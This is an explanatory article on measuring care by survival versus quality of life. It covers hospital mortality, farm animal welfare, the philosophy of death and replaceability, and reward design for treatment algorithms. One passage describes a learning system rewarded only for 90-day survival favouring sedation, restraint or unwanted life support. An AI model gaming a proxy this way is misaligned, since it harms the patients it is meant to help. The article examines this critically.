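# Survival and quality of life as measures of AI care for people and animals

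## Two ways to score care, and how they come apart

A survival-based metric measures only whether, or how long, those in someone's care stay alive. Examples are a hospital's death rate and the average lifespan of cows in a dairy herd. An experience-based metric measures what life is like for those receiving care, such as their pain, mood, comfort, or reported satisfaction. Hospitals, nursing homes and farms used both kinds long before they had computers, and both are now also used to evaluate computer systems that help with care. The two often agree, because neglect makes people and animals miserable and also kills them. But sometimes a system can score very well on one and poorly on the other.

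### Systems that alert, recommend and act

An AI-managed being is a person or animal whose treatment, surroundings or supervision a computer system sets, wholly or in part. This broad term includes modest everyday uses. Emory, a hospital group in Atlanta, extended AI fall alerts to five hospitals after reporting fewer falls in a pilot, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). A nursing home in Shenzhen uses radar and bed sensor bands to detect when a resident turns over, gets up or falls, and the system alerts staff when something looks wrong, according to Xinhua's *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系* (2026), an article on smart devices in Chinese elder care. On a dairy farm, a collar logs how much each cow moves and chews, and software flags any cow whose pattern changes. This is one form of precision livestock farming, the automatic monitoring and management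 of farm animals with sensors, cameras and software.

All of these systems issue alerts. Others recommend an action, such as a drug dose, and a person decides whether to take it. Still others act on their own, changing the treatment or the surroundings. *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies* (2026) gives the example of the "artificial pancreas", which continuously reads a glucose sensor and uses an algorithm to control an insulin pump. A simpler example is a controller that starts the fans in a poultry shed when the air gets too warm. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) distinguishes decision support from closed-loop devices that "sense and intervene", and says the distinction matters because a model error in a device that intervenes can alter the therapy directly.

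The line is a bit fuzzy. Xinhua's article also covers a care robot, a physical machine that assists, monitors or keeps company with a person receiving care. When a resident falls, this robot asks whether they need help and phones a preset emergency number if they don't answer within ten seconds. The robot does act, but only to raise an alarm.

Most current systems give alerts or recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (2026) describes models that look for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and show staff a risk score in a pop-up or on a dashboard. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2026) describes AI as a support tool without legal autonomy and finds limited evidence so far that it improves patient outcomes. Such systems affect patients only through staff, so an unanswered warning changes neither the death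 rate nor anyone's comfort, and false alarms make unanswered warnings more likely. Li Zheming, a marketing director at a Chinese supplier, concedes in Xinhua's article that some devices give false alarms so often that they add to the workload.

### Why deaths are the usual measure

Death is a practical measure of care. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, argue against the practice but acknowledge that death is easy to measure, indisputably important, and common in hospitals. Counting deaths requires no questionnaire or expensive review of case notes. They also suspect that mortality appeals to decision makers because preventing deaths gives them a clear sense of moral purpose.

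Deaths also often go with poor care. A ward that misses infections, or a barn whose ventilation fails, will usually show it in the count. For risky procedures that depend heavily on technical skill, such as heart surgery, even Lilford and Pronovost accept the death rate as a credible signal. And a high death rate is what first drew the English health regulator to the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, which became a national scandal. (Their reply is that other hospitals might have looked just as bad if anyone had investigated them as hard.)

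Death rates are a much weaker signal of the quality of care for a whole hospital. Lilford and Pronovost compare the roughly 0.25% of admissions that end in an avoidable death with the roughly 5% that end in death of any kind. By those figures, about one death in twenty is avoidable, so a comparison of total deaths mostly reflects unavoidable ones. A later review of case records at 34 English hospital trusts, discussed on the blog The Hospital Leader, estimated that 3.6% of deaths were potentially avoidable, though the reviewers agreed with one another only moderately well.

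The usual remedy is the standardised mortality ratio. It divides a hospital's deaths by the number a statistical model predicts for patients of the same age, illness and so on, and multiplies by 100. The model can correct only for what the records contain, and the correction can make the comparison less fair. Suppose diabetes is deadlier in Glasgow than in Four Oaks, a suburb of Birmingham. A model that applies the average effect of diabetes to both will predict too few deaths in Glasgow and too many in Four Oaks, and a Glasgow hospital will look worse than it is.

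### Lifetime welfare

Even if a death count included every death caused by a failure of care, it would leave out most of what happens to a patient between admission and discharge, or to a pig between birth and slaughter.

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. On some theories only affective states count towards it, meaning feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant to the one who has them, such as fear, pain or contentment. Other theories add further goods, and on some of them a longer life is good in itself. Quality of life is how good a life is over a period, as the person reports it or as others judge it from signs. Write q(t) for quality at time t, and put zero at the neutral point, the level at which a stretch of life is neither good nor bad for the one living it. If the life lasts until time T, lifetime welfare is

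W = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

which is just quality added up over the time lived. Ten years at a steady 0.5 come to 5. Two years at −0.5 come to −1. (Putting real numbers on q is a hard problem with its own literature, but invented ones are enough to see how the sum behaves.) A survival-based metric records T and nothing else in the formula. An experience-based metric usually records q, at the moments when someone asks or looks, and leaves T out.

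*The importance of considering age when quantifying wild animals' welfare* (Hecht, 2021) also treats total welfare as average welfare multiplied by lifespan. Lifespan limits the total amount of experience, good or bad, because only a living animal can experience anything. If q stays between −1 and 1, the total welfare of a life of T years lies between −T and T, so a longer life leaves room for more enjoyment and also for more suffering.

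For a whole population, Hecht weights each possible lifespan by its probability. The result, "welfare expectancy", is the welfare that a newborn can expect on average:

W₀ = Σ dₓ wₓ

Here dₓ is the probability at birth of dying at age x, and wₓ is the total welfare in a life of that length. Average lifespan alone can hide differences in when animals die and how much welfare they have. Hecht points out that a life expectancy of three years could mean that every animal lives for three years, or that two thirds live for one year and the rest for seven. If the second and third years are the best of an animal's life, every animal in the first population gets them, but two thirds of those in the second do not.

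Ranking two lives by T gives the same order as ranking them by W if the longer life is at least as good as the shorter one throughout the time both are alive, and its extra time is above the neutral point. This condition is stricter than necessary. If both lives are good on average, the longer one can be somewhat worse per year and still have the higher W. For example, a life that is 10% longer can have an average quality about 9% lower before its W falls below that of the shorter life.

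### How the rankings come apart

Survival-based metrics fail most plainly when suffering does not kill. They score two lives of the same length equally, even if one contains far more suffering. Hecht makes this point about using death rates to measure the welfare of wild animals. Death rates can reflect acute threats. If an age group starves more often, its surviving members presumably also go hungry more often. But chronic troubles such as social isolation never cause instant death. They may shorten life through illness or faster ageing, but that might show only in a comparison of full lifespans. Hecht expects death rates to respond even less to good things, like friendly company or varied, enjoyable food. On farms, a lame cow may stay in the herd for a long time, in pain at every step, without adding to the death count. Someone has to watch how she walks to detect the problem, so lameness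 is an animal-based measure, meaning one taken from the animal itself rather than from its housing.

Care can also add time below the neutral point, where every added week raises T but lowers W. This may happen to a patient whose pain no drug relieves, or to an animal with an injury that will not heal. Lilford and Pronovost warn that a focus on hospital deaths may lead to overly aggressive care, which they call inhumane. In practice, it is hard to judge whether the added time helps, because that depends on exactly where zero lies. Adding a week worth 0.05 does some good, while adding a week worth −0.05 does harm. Present measures of quality are nowhere near precise enough to tell those two weeks apart, so calculations this close to zero are unreliable.

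Keeping a person or animal safe through restriction or sedation involves a different trade-off. The extra time alive may be good, but quality of life is lower during the time they would have lived anyway. A resident who never leaves a chair will not fall while walking, and a caged hen is safe from foxes but cannot dust-bathe. Fall alerts like those Emory uses could lead to restriction or avoid it, depending on how staff respond. A nurse who gets the alert might help the patient walk to the toilet, or might tell the patient to stay in bed. Both responses prevent the fall, so a count of falls (or of deaths from falls) would be the same for each.

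Sometimes length of life is a poor measure of care because something else determines it. Producers choose the date when meat chickens are slaughtered, so all the birds that reach it live equally long, however they felt along the way, and lifespan varies only among those that die early. Nearly everyone in a hospice dies, and that doesn't mean the staff have failed. The same is true of many deaths in ordinary hospitals. In an editorial that Time quoted in 2010, Nick Black, a professor of health services research in London, wrote that about half of people die in hospital. He called it "perverse" to judge hospitals by deaths that are often expected and accepted.

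Carers can also make lives more comfortable but shorter. A farmer can let hens range outdoors and lose some to foxes. A care home can let frail residents walk where they like, despite the risk of falls. Either choice might be right, but an experience-based metric will not show the resulting deaths, because it covers only the living. The metric can even improve when nobody is better off. For example, if a home has 80 residents with a quality of life of 0.7 and 20 with 0.2, the average is 0.6. If the 20 unhappy residents die, the average among the living rises to 0.7.

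### Two homes, and then a third

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Homes A and B each have 100 residents. In Home A, 10 residents die in a year, and quality of life is 0.6. Home B watches its residents more closely and lets them do less. Over the same period, 6 die there, and quality of life is 0.4.

If deaths fall evenly over the year, a resident who dies has lived through half of it on average. The 10 deaths in home A therefore cost 5 resident-years out of 100, which leaves 0.95 of a year per resident. In home B the figure is 0.97. Welfare per resident is then

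- home A: 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57
- home B: 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.39

Home B has 40% fewer deaths than home A but about a third less welfare. To match home A's welfare, it would need a quality of about 0.59 (0.57 divided by 0.97), which is almost as high as home A's. Over a single year, four extra survivors make up for only a tiny loss of quality across the other residents.

But the one-year horizon is unfair to home B, because it gives the same credit to a resident who dies on the last day of December as to one who lives for another decade. If every survivor lives three more years and quality in each home stays the same, home A reaches 3.65 years per resident and a welfare of 2.19, and home B reaches 3.79 years and 1.52. The break-even quality changes only slightly, to 0.58, because keeping home B's residents safe lowers their quality of life for as long as they live.

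If the restrictions last only for the first year and everyone then lives at a quality of 0.6, Home B's total rises to 2.08, and it would break even with a first-year quality of about 0.51. At its actual first-year quality of 0.4, Home B would still need its survivors to live about seven and a half more years, rather than three, for the four saved lives to make up for everyone's bad year. Survival for that long is unlikely if the residents are 90 but very likely if they are 30.

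Home C is comfortable but rather careless. Its quality is 0.7, and 30 of its 100 residents die in the first year. The table assumes that each home's quality stays constant and that all survivors live exactly three more years.

| Home | Deaths in year 1, of 100 | Quality | Welfare over 1 year | Welfare over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 2.19 |
| B | 6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 1.52 |
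| C | 30 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 2.07 |

Home B has the fewest deaths, and home C has the highest quality of life. Home C also stays narrowly ahead on welfare over one year, but home A overtakes it over four years. Adding up quality over time therefore does not protect against the mirror case if the period is too short.

Real survival metrics can also miss deaths that fall outside their time window. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator*, a study of cancer operations in a Japanese national database, found that deaths within 30 days made up only 39% to 53% of surgery-related deaths, depending on the operation. Capturing 90% of them required a window of 120 to 150 days.

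### When the measure becomes the target

A death rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Once someone makes a proxy the target, it tends to stop tracking what it stands for. This is called the Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It happens because there are usually several ways to change a proxy, and improving what it stands for is seldom the easiest.

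The easiest way to improve a death rate without improving care is to change the records. Some Canadian hospitals brought their standardised mortality ratio from above 100 to below it within 12 months by recoding patients as palliative, with no change in care, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. Another way is to choose which patients to treat. After New York State published the death rates of individual heart surgeons, some high-risk patients could not get surgery, according to *Using a National Representative Sample* (Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues, 2019).

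Care teams can also change when patients die. In 2019 the newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey, based partly on recordings of staff meetings. Darryl Young, aged 61, had received a heart transplant there in September 2018 and never woke up, and the team believed he never would. Federal regulators judged transplant programmes by the share of patients alive one year after surgery, and a programme that fell too far short could lose its Medicare funding, which usually meant closure. Six of the 38 patients who had received hearts at Newark in 2018 had already died, leaving a survival rate of 84.2%. A seventh death would have lowered it to 81.6%, against a national figure of 91.5%.

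At a meeting in April 2019, the programme's director said staff "need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum," the date of the next federal report. The director also cautioned them against offering the family palliative care before September, when the year would be up. On the recordings, the director calls this unethical but defends it on the grounds that the programme can't save anyone if it closes. The hospital replied that selected extracts from long and complex discussions could distort their intent, and that its programme had consistently met regulatory guidelines. Young died in 2022, and his sister sued the hospital and a cardiologist for negligence, as Becker's ASC reported in *Newark Beth Israel Medical Center, cardiologist accused of negligence*.

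In the formula's terms, the plan was to extend T when the staff had every reason to think q was near zero. This did nothing for Young's welfare but added 2.6 percentage points to the programme's survival rate.

To find out how common this practice is, Qiu and colleagues examined 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011. They expected that if hospitals were prolonging lives to get past a 30-day target, deaths would jump just after day 30. They compared days 26–30 with days 31–35 and found no significant rise at any hospital. This is weak evidence, because the test seems to have compared only five daily death rates with five others at each hospital. If so, the p-value could not fall below about 0.008, even if all five later rates were higher. Qiu and colleagues required a p-value below 0.00029, to allow for testing so many hospitals, so no hospital could have shown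 a significant rise. Their combined survival curve is more persuasive, since it shows no visible drop around day 30. However, among US heart-surgery patients between 2005 and 2009, deaths in hospital did rise abruptly at about that point. The Newark recordings are good evidence that the practice exists, but its frequency is still unknown.

Regulators can weaken the incentive. *A substantial change in how transplant centers are regulated* (2019) reports that the US Medicare agency dropped outcome requirements for re-approving transplant centres in September 2019. Lilford and Pronovost see no harm in collecting death rates, but object to rewards and penalties that depend on them. They would rather audit whether staff do what the evidence recommends, such as giving anticoagulants before a hip replacement, partly because a hospital can then see from a bad audit result what to fix.

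Experience-based metrics are no safer as targets. A care home paid for satisfaction scores can coach its residents or survey them just after lunch. The problem is worse for software that learns, because from the first day it is trained to maximise a proxy, the score given by its reward function. If that function gives one point for each patient alive after 90 days and nothing for anything else, heavy sedation, restraint and unwanted life support lose no points, and training will favour any of them that keeps more patients alive to day 90.

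## Ethical arguments for and against counting years of life

In the invented example of the care homes, home B had fewer deaths than home A but less welfare. To conclude that home A gives better care, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. Care is for the sake of the one who receives it.
2. What matters for that one's sake is how well its life goes.
3. How well a life goes depends on its quality as well as its length.
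4. A survival-based metric registers only length.

Therefore, such a metric can rank a worse life above a better one. This conclusion is modest, since it leaves open how often this happens. The fourth premise is true by definition, but each of the other three has critics.

### Whom care is for

Apart from the cows' own welfare, a dairy farmer has a good reason to count deaths, because a dead cow gives no milk. Hospitals also serve people other than the patient, such as a family that wants time to say goodbye.

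This objection mostly shows that there are two questions. For farm animals, *Is ‘a life worth living’ a concept worth having?* (Yeates, 2011) distinguishes whether a life is worth living for the animal from whether prolonging it is worth the keeper's while. A death count can be a good measure of a farm's losses but a poor measure of the cows' welfare.

### The equal value of lives

Many people believe that every human life has equal value, whatever its quality. They can reject the premise that welfare is all that matters when we act for a patient's sake. On their view, saving a miserable man of 80 achieves as much as saving a cheerful man of the same age, and a count of survivors at least gives the two equal weight.

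In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a man who has one more day to live and will spend it lying in bed. Killing him painlessly would deprive him of almost no welfare, yet it seems seriously wrong. McMahan thinks it is wrong because it fails to respect the man as an autonomous person.

But respect gives death counts only limited support. Respecting the man means not killing him, but it also means not treating him against his will, so if he refuses treatment, respecting him may add a death to the count. The plan to keep Darryl Young alive until the reporting date would have helped his transplant programme's survival rate, but it showed him little respect. The principle that lives have equal value is mainly about whom to save. The staff of homes A and B could both hold it sincerely, and home B's residents would still have a worse year. The principle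 does rule out using low quality scores to decide who gets saved. Such use of scores is a real worry for disabled people, who often rate their own lives higher than outsiders do.

### Life as the condition of every other good

Someone must be alive for anything good to happen to them, which may be a reason to give length of life special weight. But being alive is also necessary for anything bad to happen, so a further argument is needed to show that living is good in itself.

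Nagel (1970), in *Death*, observes that people widely regard perception, desire, activity and thought as great benefits in themselves, even though these make misery possible as well as happiness. If they are benefits in themselves, being alive and conscious adds value beyond whatever one feels, and fewer lives fall below the neutral point than a tally of pleasures and pains would suggest.

The bonus would have to be very large to justify ranking the homes by deaths alone. If it adds 0.3 to the quality of life in both homes, home A's welfare over one year rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 and home B's to 0.97 × 0.7 = 0.68, so home B is still about a fifth worse off. Home B's welfare equals home A's only when the bonus reaches about 9, which is 15 times home A's original quality of 0.6. Over four years, the bonus would still have to be nearly 5. A bonus that large makes almost any difference in comfort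 trivial, and few people live as if they believed in it.

Nagel limits the extra value of being alive to conscious life. He says almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and spending the next twenty years in a coma, then dying without waking. A survival-based metric would count all twenty years in full.

Adding up quality over time has its own problem, which Kraut (2024) discusses as "McTaggart's oyster", after the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. The oyster feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but it lives for a very long time. If its quality of life is 0.01 and that of a marvellous human life is 1, the oyster's total exceeds that of a 90-year human life after 9,000 years. Many people refuse to believe that the oyster then has the better life. If they are right, some differences in quality outweigh any difference in length, and the lifetime-welfare formula gives length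 too much weight. That strengthens the case against counting years, but it also means the formula is not settled.

### Is experience all that counts?

The best-known argument against measuring only how life feels comes from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). Nozick imagines a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain to give you any experiences you like. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing you were in the tank. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

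Nozick thinks people care about more than how their lives feel, and he suggests three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years floating in a tank that supplies experiences is neither brave nor kind. And they want contact with a reality that people did not make. In a 1989 text, he describes a more ordinary deception, in which a man's friends only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few parents would want this life for a child, however pleasant it feels.

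A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings matter in themselves, can reply that people's refusal to enter the machine proves little. They might refuse because they distrust the machine, or because they cannot help imagining that they would discover the fraud. Nozick tries to rule this out by stipulating that the machine works and that users forget having entered it, but people's intuitions may not reflect those stipulations. It is also hard to say exactly what his argument is. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares the four-paragraph passage to a Rorschach test because different readers find different arguments in it. The deception case seems stronger than the machine case, since it needs no strange technology. A milder version would be a nursing-home resident who takes comfort from a robot she believes to be alive.

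Nozick also doubts that total happiness is all that matters, even when only experience is considered. Most people would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, and would give up a little total happiness to have it. An average of mood scores misses this difference because it ignores the order in which the moods occur.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a separate problem, adaptive preferences. People who have had little for a long time may stop wanting more. A woman who has never had enough food, or any say in her own household, may report that she is satisfied, and a survey will record her as content. Similarly, care home residents who have spent a year in their chairs may say that they don't mind. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well, move about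 freely and take part in decisions.

How far this counts against the experience view depends on whether the residents' feelings have adapted. If the residents have only learned not to complain, the survey measures their feelings badly, and a hedonist will want a better one. If their feelings have changed too, the hedonist has to conclude that they are now doing fine, which critics of the experience view find hard to accept. But the critics' alternative is also risky, because anyone allowed to dismiss a person's contentment as mere adaptation may override what that person wants.

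Painless killing is the clearest problem for experience-based metrics. If all 100 residents of a home have a quality of life of 0.6, and someone kills ten of them in their sleep without the others ever finding out, the average among the living is still 0.6.

Many people accept that a painless death is not a welfare problem for an animal, though few would say the same of a person. The Conversation's *Humane and human don't mean the same thing* reports that animal welfare scientists do not consider death a welfare issue if the animal loses consciousness immediately. On this view, a chicken slaughtered after forty-odd days had no welfare problem if those days were good. In *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, Harman (2011) argues against a closely related view, which she calls the "Surprising Claim": that there are strong moral reasons not to hurt animals but no strong reasons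 not to kill them in their prime.

McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, explains why it is odd to count an animal's suffering but not its happiness. When a patient cannot consent, people think it right to cause suffering to save the patient's life if the future good in that life outweighs the suffering. If an animal's suffering mattered but its happiness did not, it would be wrong, other things equal, to let any animal exist, since every animal is at risk of suffering. An animal's good days must therefore count for something, but this does not settle whether losing them is a harm.

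### What makes death bad

Epicurus, a Greek philosopher who died in 270 BC, denied that death harms the person who dies. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he writes that "death is nothing to us" because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. He adds that the wise seek the most pleasant time and not merely the longest, just as people don't simply choose the largest portion of food.

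The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) sets out an argument that being dead is not bad for you, although dying painfully can be. According to this argument, only experiences are good or bad in themselves, and anything else can be bad for you only by causing bad experiences. Being dead is not an experience, and it causes no bad experiences.

The argument that death is not bad for the one who dies relies on the weak claim that an event is good or bad for someone only because of the experiences it causes. An anaesthetic before surgery is good for the patient because it prevents pain, whether or not it leads to any pleasure. Someone who is drugged and sleeps through a daughter's wedding is worse off because of the joy they miss. If preventing experiences counts too, even a hedonist can say that death is bad because of the pleasure it prevents. Believing that only experience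 is good therefore does not justify ignoring deaths when choosing metrics.

The deprivation account builds on this. Nagel argues that death is bad because of the good life it takes away, and for no other reason. If someone dies at time D and would otherwise have lived until T, the loss is the part of the lifetime sum that never happens:

L = ∫ q(t) dt, from D to T

Death is good for the one who dies when the years they lose would have been bad on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies at 25. If she would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five bad ones, her death is bad for her. If the 25 years would have been bad and only the last five good, it may be better for her to die.

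Critics ask when the loss from death happens, since nobody is left to suffer it. Nagel replies that many misfortunes depend on a person's history and possibilities and have no exact date. He also answers the Roman poet Lucretius, who argued that people shouldn't mind the time after their death because they don't mind the time before their birth. Nagel says that death takes away time a person would otherwise have had, but that nobody could have been born much earlier than they were, because the person born then would have been someone else.

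A harder problem is deciding which missing goods to count. Most people miss out on a great deal by not being geniuses, but few call that a harm. A man who dies at 95 loses something, but if we compare his life with one of 150 years, every death counts as a disaster and the account is of little use for judging care. A hospital needs to compare how long a patient lived with how long the patient could have lived under good treatment.

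McMahan finds another fault. If the harm of death is simply the amount of good life lost, the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist. If people begin to exist at conception, the death of a newly fertilised egg would be a greater misfortune for it than death at 20 is for a young adult. He therefore adds a second factor, the strength of the ties between the individual now and the individual who would have enjoyed the future goods. Memories, lasting desires and plans all form such ties, and they normally weaken over time. McMahan does not say how to weigh the two factors, but a simple version multiplies them:

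L = ∫ c(t) q(t) dt, from D to T

Here c(t) ranges from 0 (no connection to oneself at time t) to 1 (complete connection). Setting c to 1 at all times gives the plain deprivation account. The table applies the three views to invented cases, each with a constant c.

| Who dies | Years lost | Quality | Tie (c) | Loss: Epicurus | Loss: deprivation | Loss: with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person aged 40 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 24 | 19.2 |
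| Person with advanced dementia | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Young chicken | 7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.21 |

Under both versions of the deprivation account, death is a very large loss for the person aged 40. A measure that leaves out this loss can be defended only if Epicurus was right that death is not bad for the person who dies.

On both versions, a person with advanced dementia loses little by dying, partly because they have already lost so much. In a similar case described by Nagel, a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, and a carer meets all his remaining wants. He doesn't mind his condition, but it is a catastrophe for the person he was. Neither survival nor quality-of-life metrics reflect this, because he is alive and content. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* notes that Alzheimer's disease can progress slowly and last a long time,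 so someone may spend years in a state that counts as a success on both metrics. Still, his present comfort is real, and carers can affect little else. The smallness of the loss also doesn't make killing him acceptable, although McMahan's appeal to respect for autonomous persons is harder to apply to someone who has lost his autonomy.

The chicken's death is more than twice as great a loss as that of the person with dementia if its weak tie to its future is not discounted, and about an equal loss if it is. These results come from the invented numbers, and it is doubtful that one quality scale fits both species. McMahan (2008) argues in *Eating animals the nice way* that animals can suffer physically about as much as people but miss out on goods such as achievement and knowledge. McMahan suspects that chickens have weaker ties to their future than cows, and cows weaker ties than pigs, but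 that all three have some.

McMahan admits that the discount has an awkward consequence. Suppose an animal will die painlessly unless someone saves it. If saved, it will have a few happy days, five neutral years, and then weeks of intense suffering. Because the animal's ties to its distant future are weak, the discount reduces the weight of that suffering and implies that the animal should be saved, which looks wrong. To fix this, McMahan borrows the principle that the prospect of a bad life is a reason not to create it, while the prospect of a good life is no reason, or a weaker one, to create it. Future suffering then counts in full even where future happiness does not. This resolves the case, but the principle is an addition to the theory and does not follow from the idea of ties.

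### Replacing one animal with another

Farms usually replace dead animals. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without it there would be no pigs. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument, which holds that killing one animal does no overall harm if another takes its place, has an equally pleasant life, and would not otherwise have existed.

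Chickens can live for about eight years, according to McMahan. A farmer could keep one hen for those eight years, or use the same space for about 70 birds in a row, each killed painlessly at 42 days. If all the days are equally good, both options give the same total of good days and the same average quality of life, but the average lifespan is almost 99% shorter with the 70 birds.

Whether this is a problem depends on whose welfare counts. What Singer calls the total view holds that we should maximise welfare, even by creating new beings to have it, so the 70 birds are as good as the one. The prior-existence view counts only beings that will exist whatever we choose, so the welfare of later birds cannot make up for killing the first. Singer finds the prior-existence view hard to defend. He uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a woman who waits three months before conceiving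 will have a healthy child instead of a different child with a disability. Most people think she should wait. But the disabled child, whose life is worth living, could not complain if she didn't, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. Explaining why she should wait therefore requires giving some weight to the welfare of people who might never exist.

Singer limits the replaceability argument to conscious beings that have no idea of their own future and so no want to go on living. A self-aware being may have that want, and creating another being does not satisfy it. He adds that the argument cannot defend factory farms, where animals' lives seem to be a burden to them, and that if it applies to animals, it must also apply to humans at a similar mental level. In a later exchange published by the National Humanities Center (2011), he cited experiments with scrub jays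 and accepted that the ability to anticipate the future comes in degrees, which makes it harder to class a chicken as simply replaceable.

In reply to Stephen's joke, McMahan argues that existing cannot be *better* for a pig than never existing, because there is no pig for whom never existing would have been worse. So the demand for bacon does pigs no favour by causing them to exist, and their deaths cannot be justified as a return for one. This argument does not refute the total view, on which only the amount of good matters, not who is better off.

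Another reply, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is that wanting to live doesn't protect a person if the aim is to maximise satisfied wants, since a new person's wants can replace the old ones. Singer answers that creating a want is like taking on a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. Nobody makes themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. McMahan (2025) objects in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* that if satisfying wants only cancels debts, it never makes a life good, and since every life leaves some wants unmet, nobody should have children. Singer avoids this by counting pleasure and other goods separately. But if those goods can outweigh a new child's unmet wants, they should also be able to outweigh one person's wish to live, as long as enough happy people replace that person. This objection seems right. McMahan still thinks, for other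 reasons, that some animals are replaceable and people are not.

### A life worth living

In 2009 the Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, proposed that every farm animal should have "a life worth living". As Yeates quotes the test, the balance of an animal's experiences "must be positive over its lifetime". The Council thought full compliance with the law should guarantee this much.

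Yeates builds the idea up from single experiences. A pleasant experience is worth having and an unpleasant one is worth avoiding. The same reasoning applies to all of an animal's experiences at one moment, over a period, and over its whole life. The zero point is a state without experience, such as anaesthesia or death. A life below zero is a "life worth avoiding". In the lifetime-welfare formula, the test is only whether W is above zero.

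The threshold of a life worth living is less arbitrary than words like "severe" or "humane", and ordinary shoppers can understand it. It also helps with decisions about euthanasia if it is applied to the time an animal has left. A dog that has had ten good years and faces a painful month has had a life worth living, but the good years don't justify putting it through that month.

The limits are just as plain:

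- It gives no credit for anything above zero, so a barely tolerable life passes along with a wonderful one.
- It doesn't require a long life. Yeates imagines a strain of chicken that would suffer if it lived beyond 60 days. Birds killed after 32 pleasant days pass the test.
- It permits cruelty, as long as enough pleasure makes up for it. A bull with a good life on pasture passes even if he dies in a bullfight.

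Requiring *every* animal to pass can also favour the system with the lower average quality of life. Suppose, adapting one of Yeates's examples, that 100 hens in improved cages all have a quality of 0.05. In a free-range flock, 80 hens enjoy the range and have 0.5, while 20 never go out, suffer from parasites and feather-pecking, and have −0.1. The free-range average is 0.38, more than seven times the cage figure, but only the cages pass. Requiring every animal to pass is a choice about fairness between animals, though this is not apparent from the phrase "a life worth living". One might defend the choice by saying that the 80 hens' pleasure is no consolation to the 20.

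### What each theory of welfare would measure

All these disputes turn partly on what quality of life consists of, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three families.

Hedonists value only feelings, so for them an experience-based metric measures the right thing. Unless they agree with Epicurus that death is not bad for the one who dies, they also need to count deaths and weight each one by how much good time it took away.

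Desire theorists hold that life goes well when a person gets what they want, whether or not they notice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother wants her distant child to be happy, and the child is. On this view, her life goes better even if she never hears of it, and no mood score would detect the improvement. How much survival matters depends on which desires a person has. McMahan uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between wants that matter only if one stays alive, such as wanting water, and wants that give one a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book. A patient with many wants of the second kind has a lot to lose by dying, while a patient who has none and refuses further treatment may lose nothing. The natural measure is asking people what they want and checking whether they got it, but the answers are less trustworthy when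 people have adapted their preferences to their circumstances. Researchers cannot ask a chicken what it wants, and it probably has few wants that reach beyond the next few hours.

Objective-list theorists think that some things, typically including friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Nozick's contact with reality would also belong on the list, since he says it matters whether or not anyone desires it. Of the theories of wellbeing, these give survival-based metrics the most support, because life itself can be on the list. Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities starts with living to the end of a life of normal length, but she excludes life so reduced that it is not worth living, and survival is only one entry among several. For animals, the obvious candidate is natural behaviour, but Yeates asks why behaving as its ancestors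 did should be valuable in itself to an animal.

If a resident of home B is content in her chair, a hedonist will judge that she is doing well. A desire theorist will ask whether she still wants to walk to the garden. An objective-list theorist may say that she has lost something by no longer walking there, even if she has stopped wanting to.

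## Treatment algorithms trained for survival, for pain relief, or for both

Whoever writes a learning algorithm's reward function has to decide beforehand how much a death matters compared with a day of pain, because the algorithm needs a single number to learn from. A hospital can instead publish its deaths and its patients' pain scores side by side and let readers weigh them. Much of the research on this comes from intensive care, where staff record patients' condition and treatment in great detail.

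### Learning from past patients

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explain how it works with medical records. It has four main parts:

- the state, meaning what the records show about a patient at a given time, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results
- the action, meaning the treatment given next, such as a drug dose
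- the reward, a number that scores what follows
- the policy, a rule that picks an action for each state.

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For each state and action, it estimates the total that will follow if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each estimate builds on the estimate for the next step, so a death on day three lowers the estimated value of the doses on day one that led to it. Later rewards usually count a little less than earlier ones. A discount factor of 0.99, for example, reduces a reward's weight by 1% for each step of delay.

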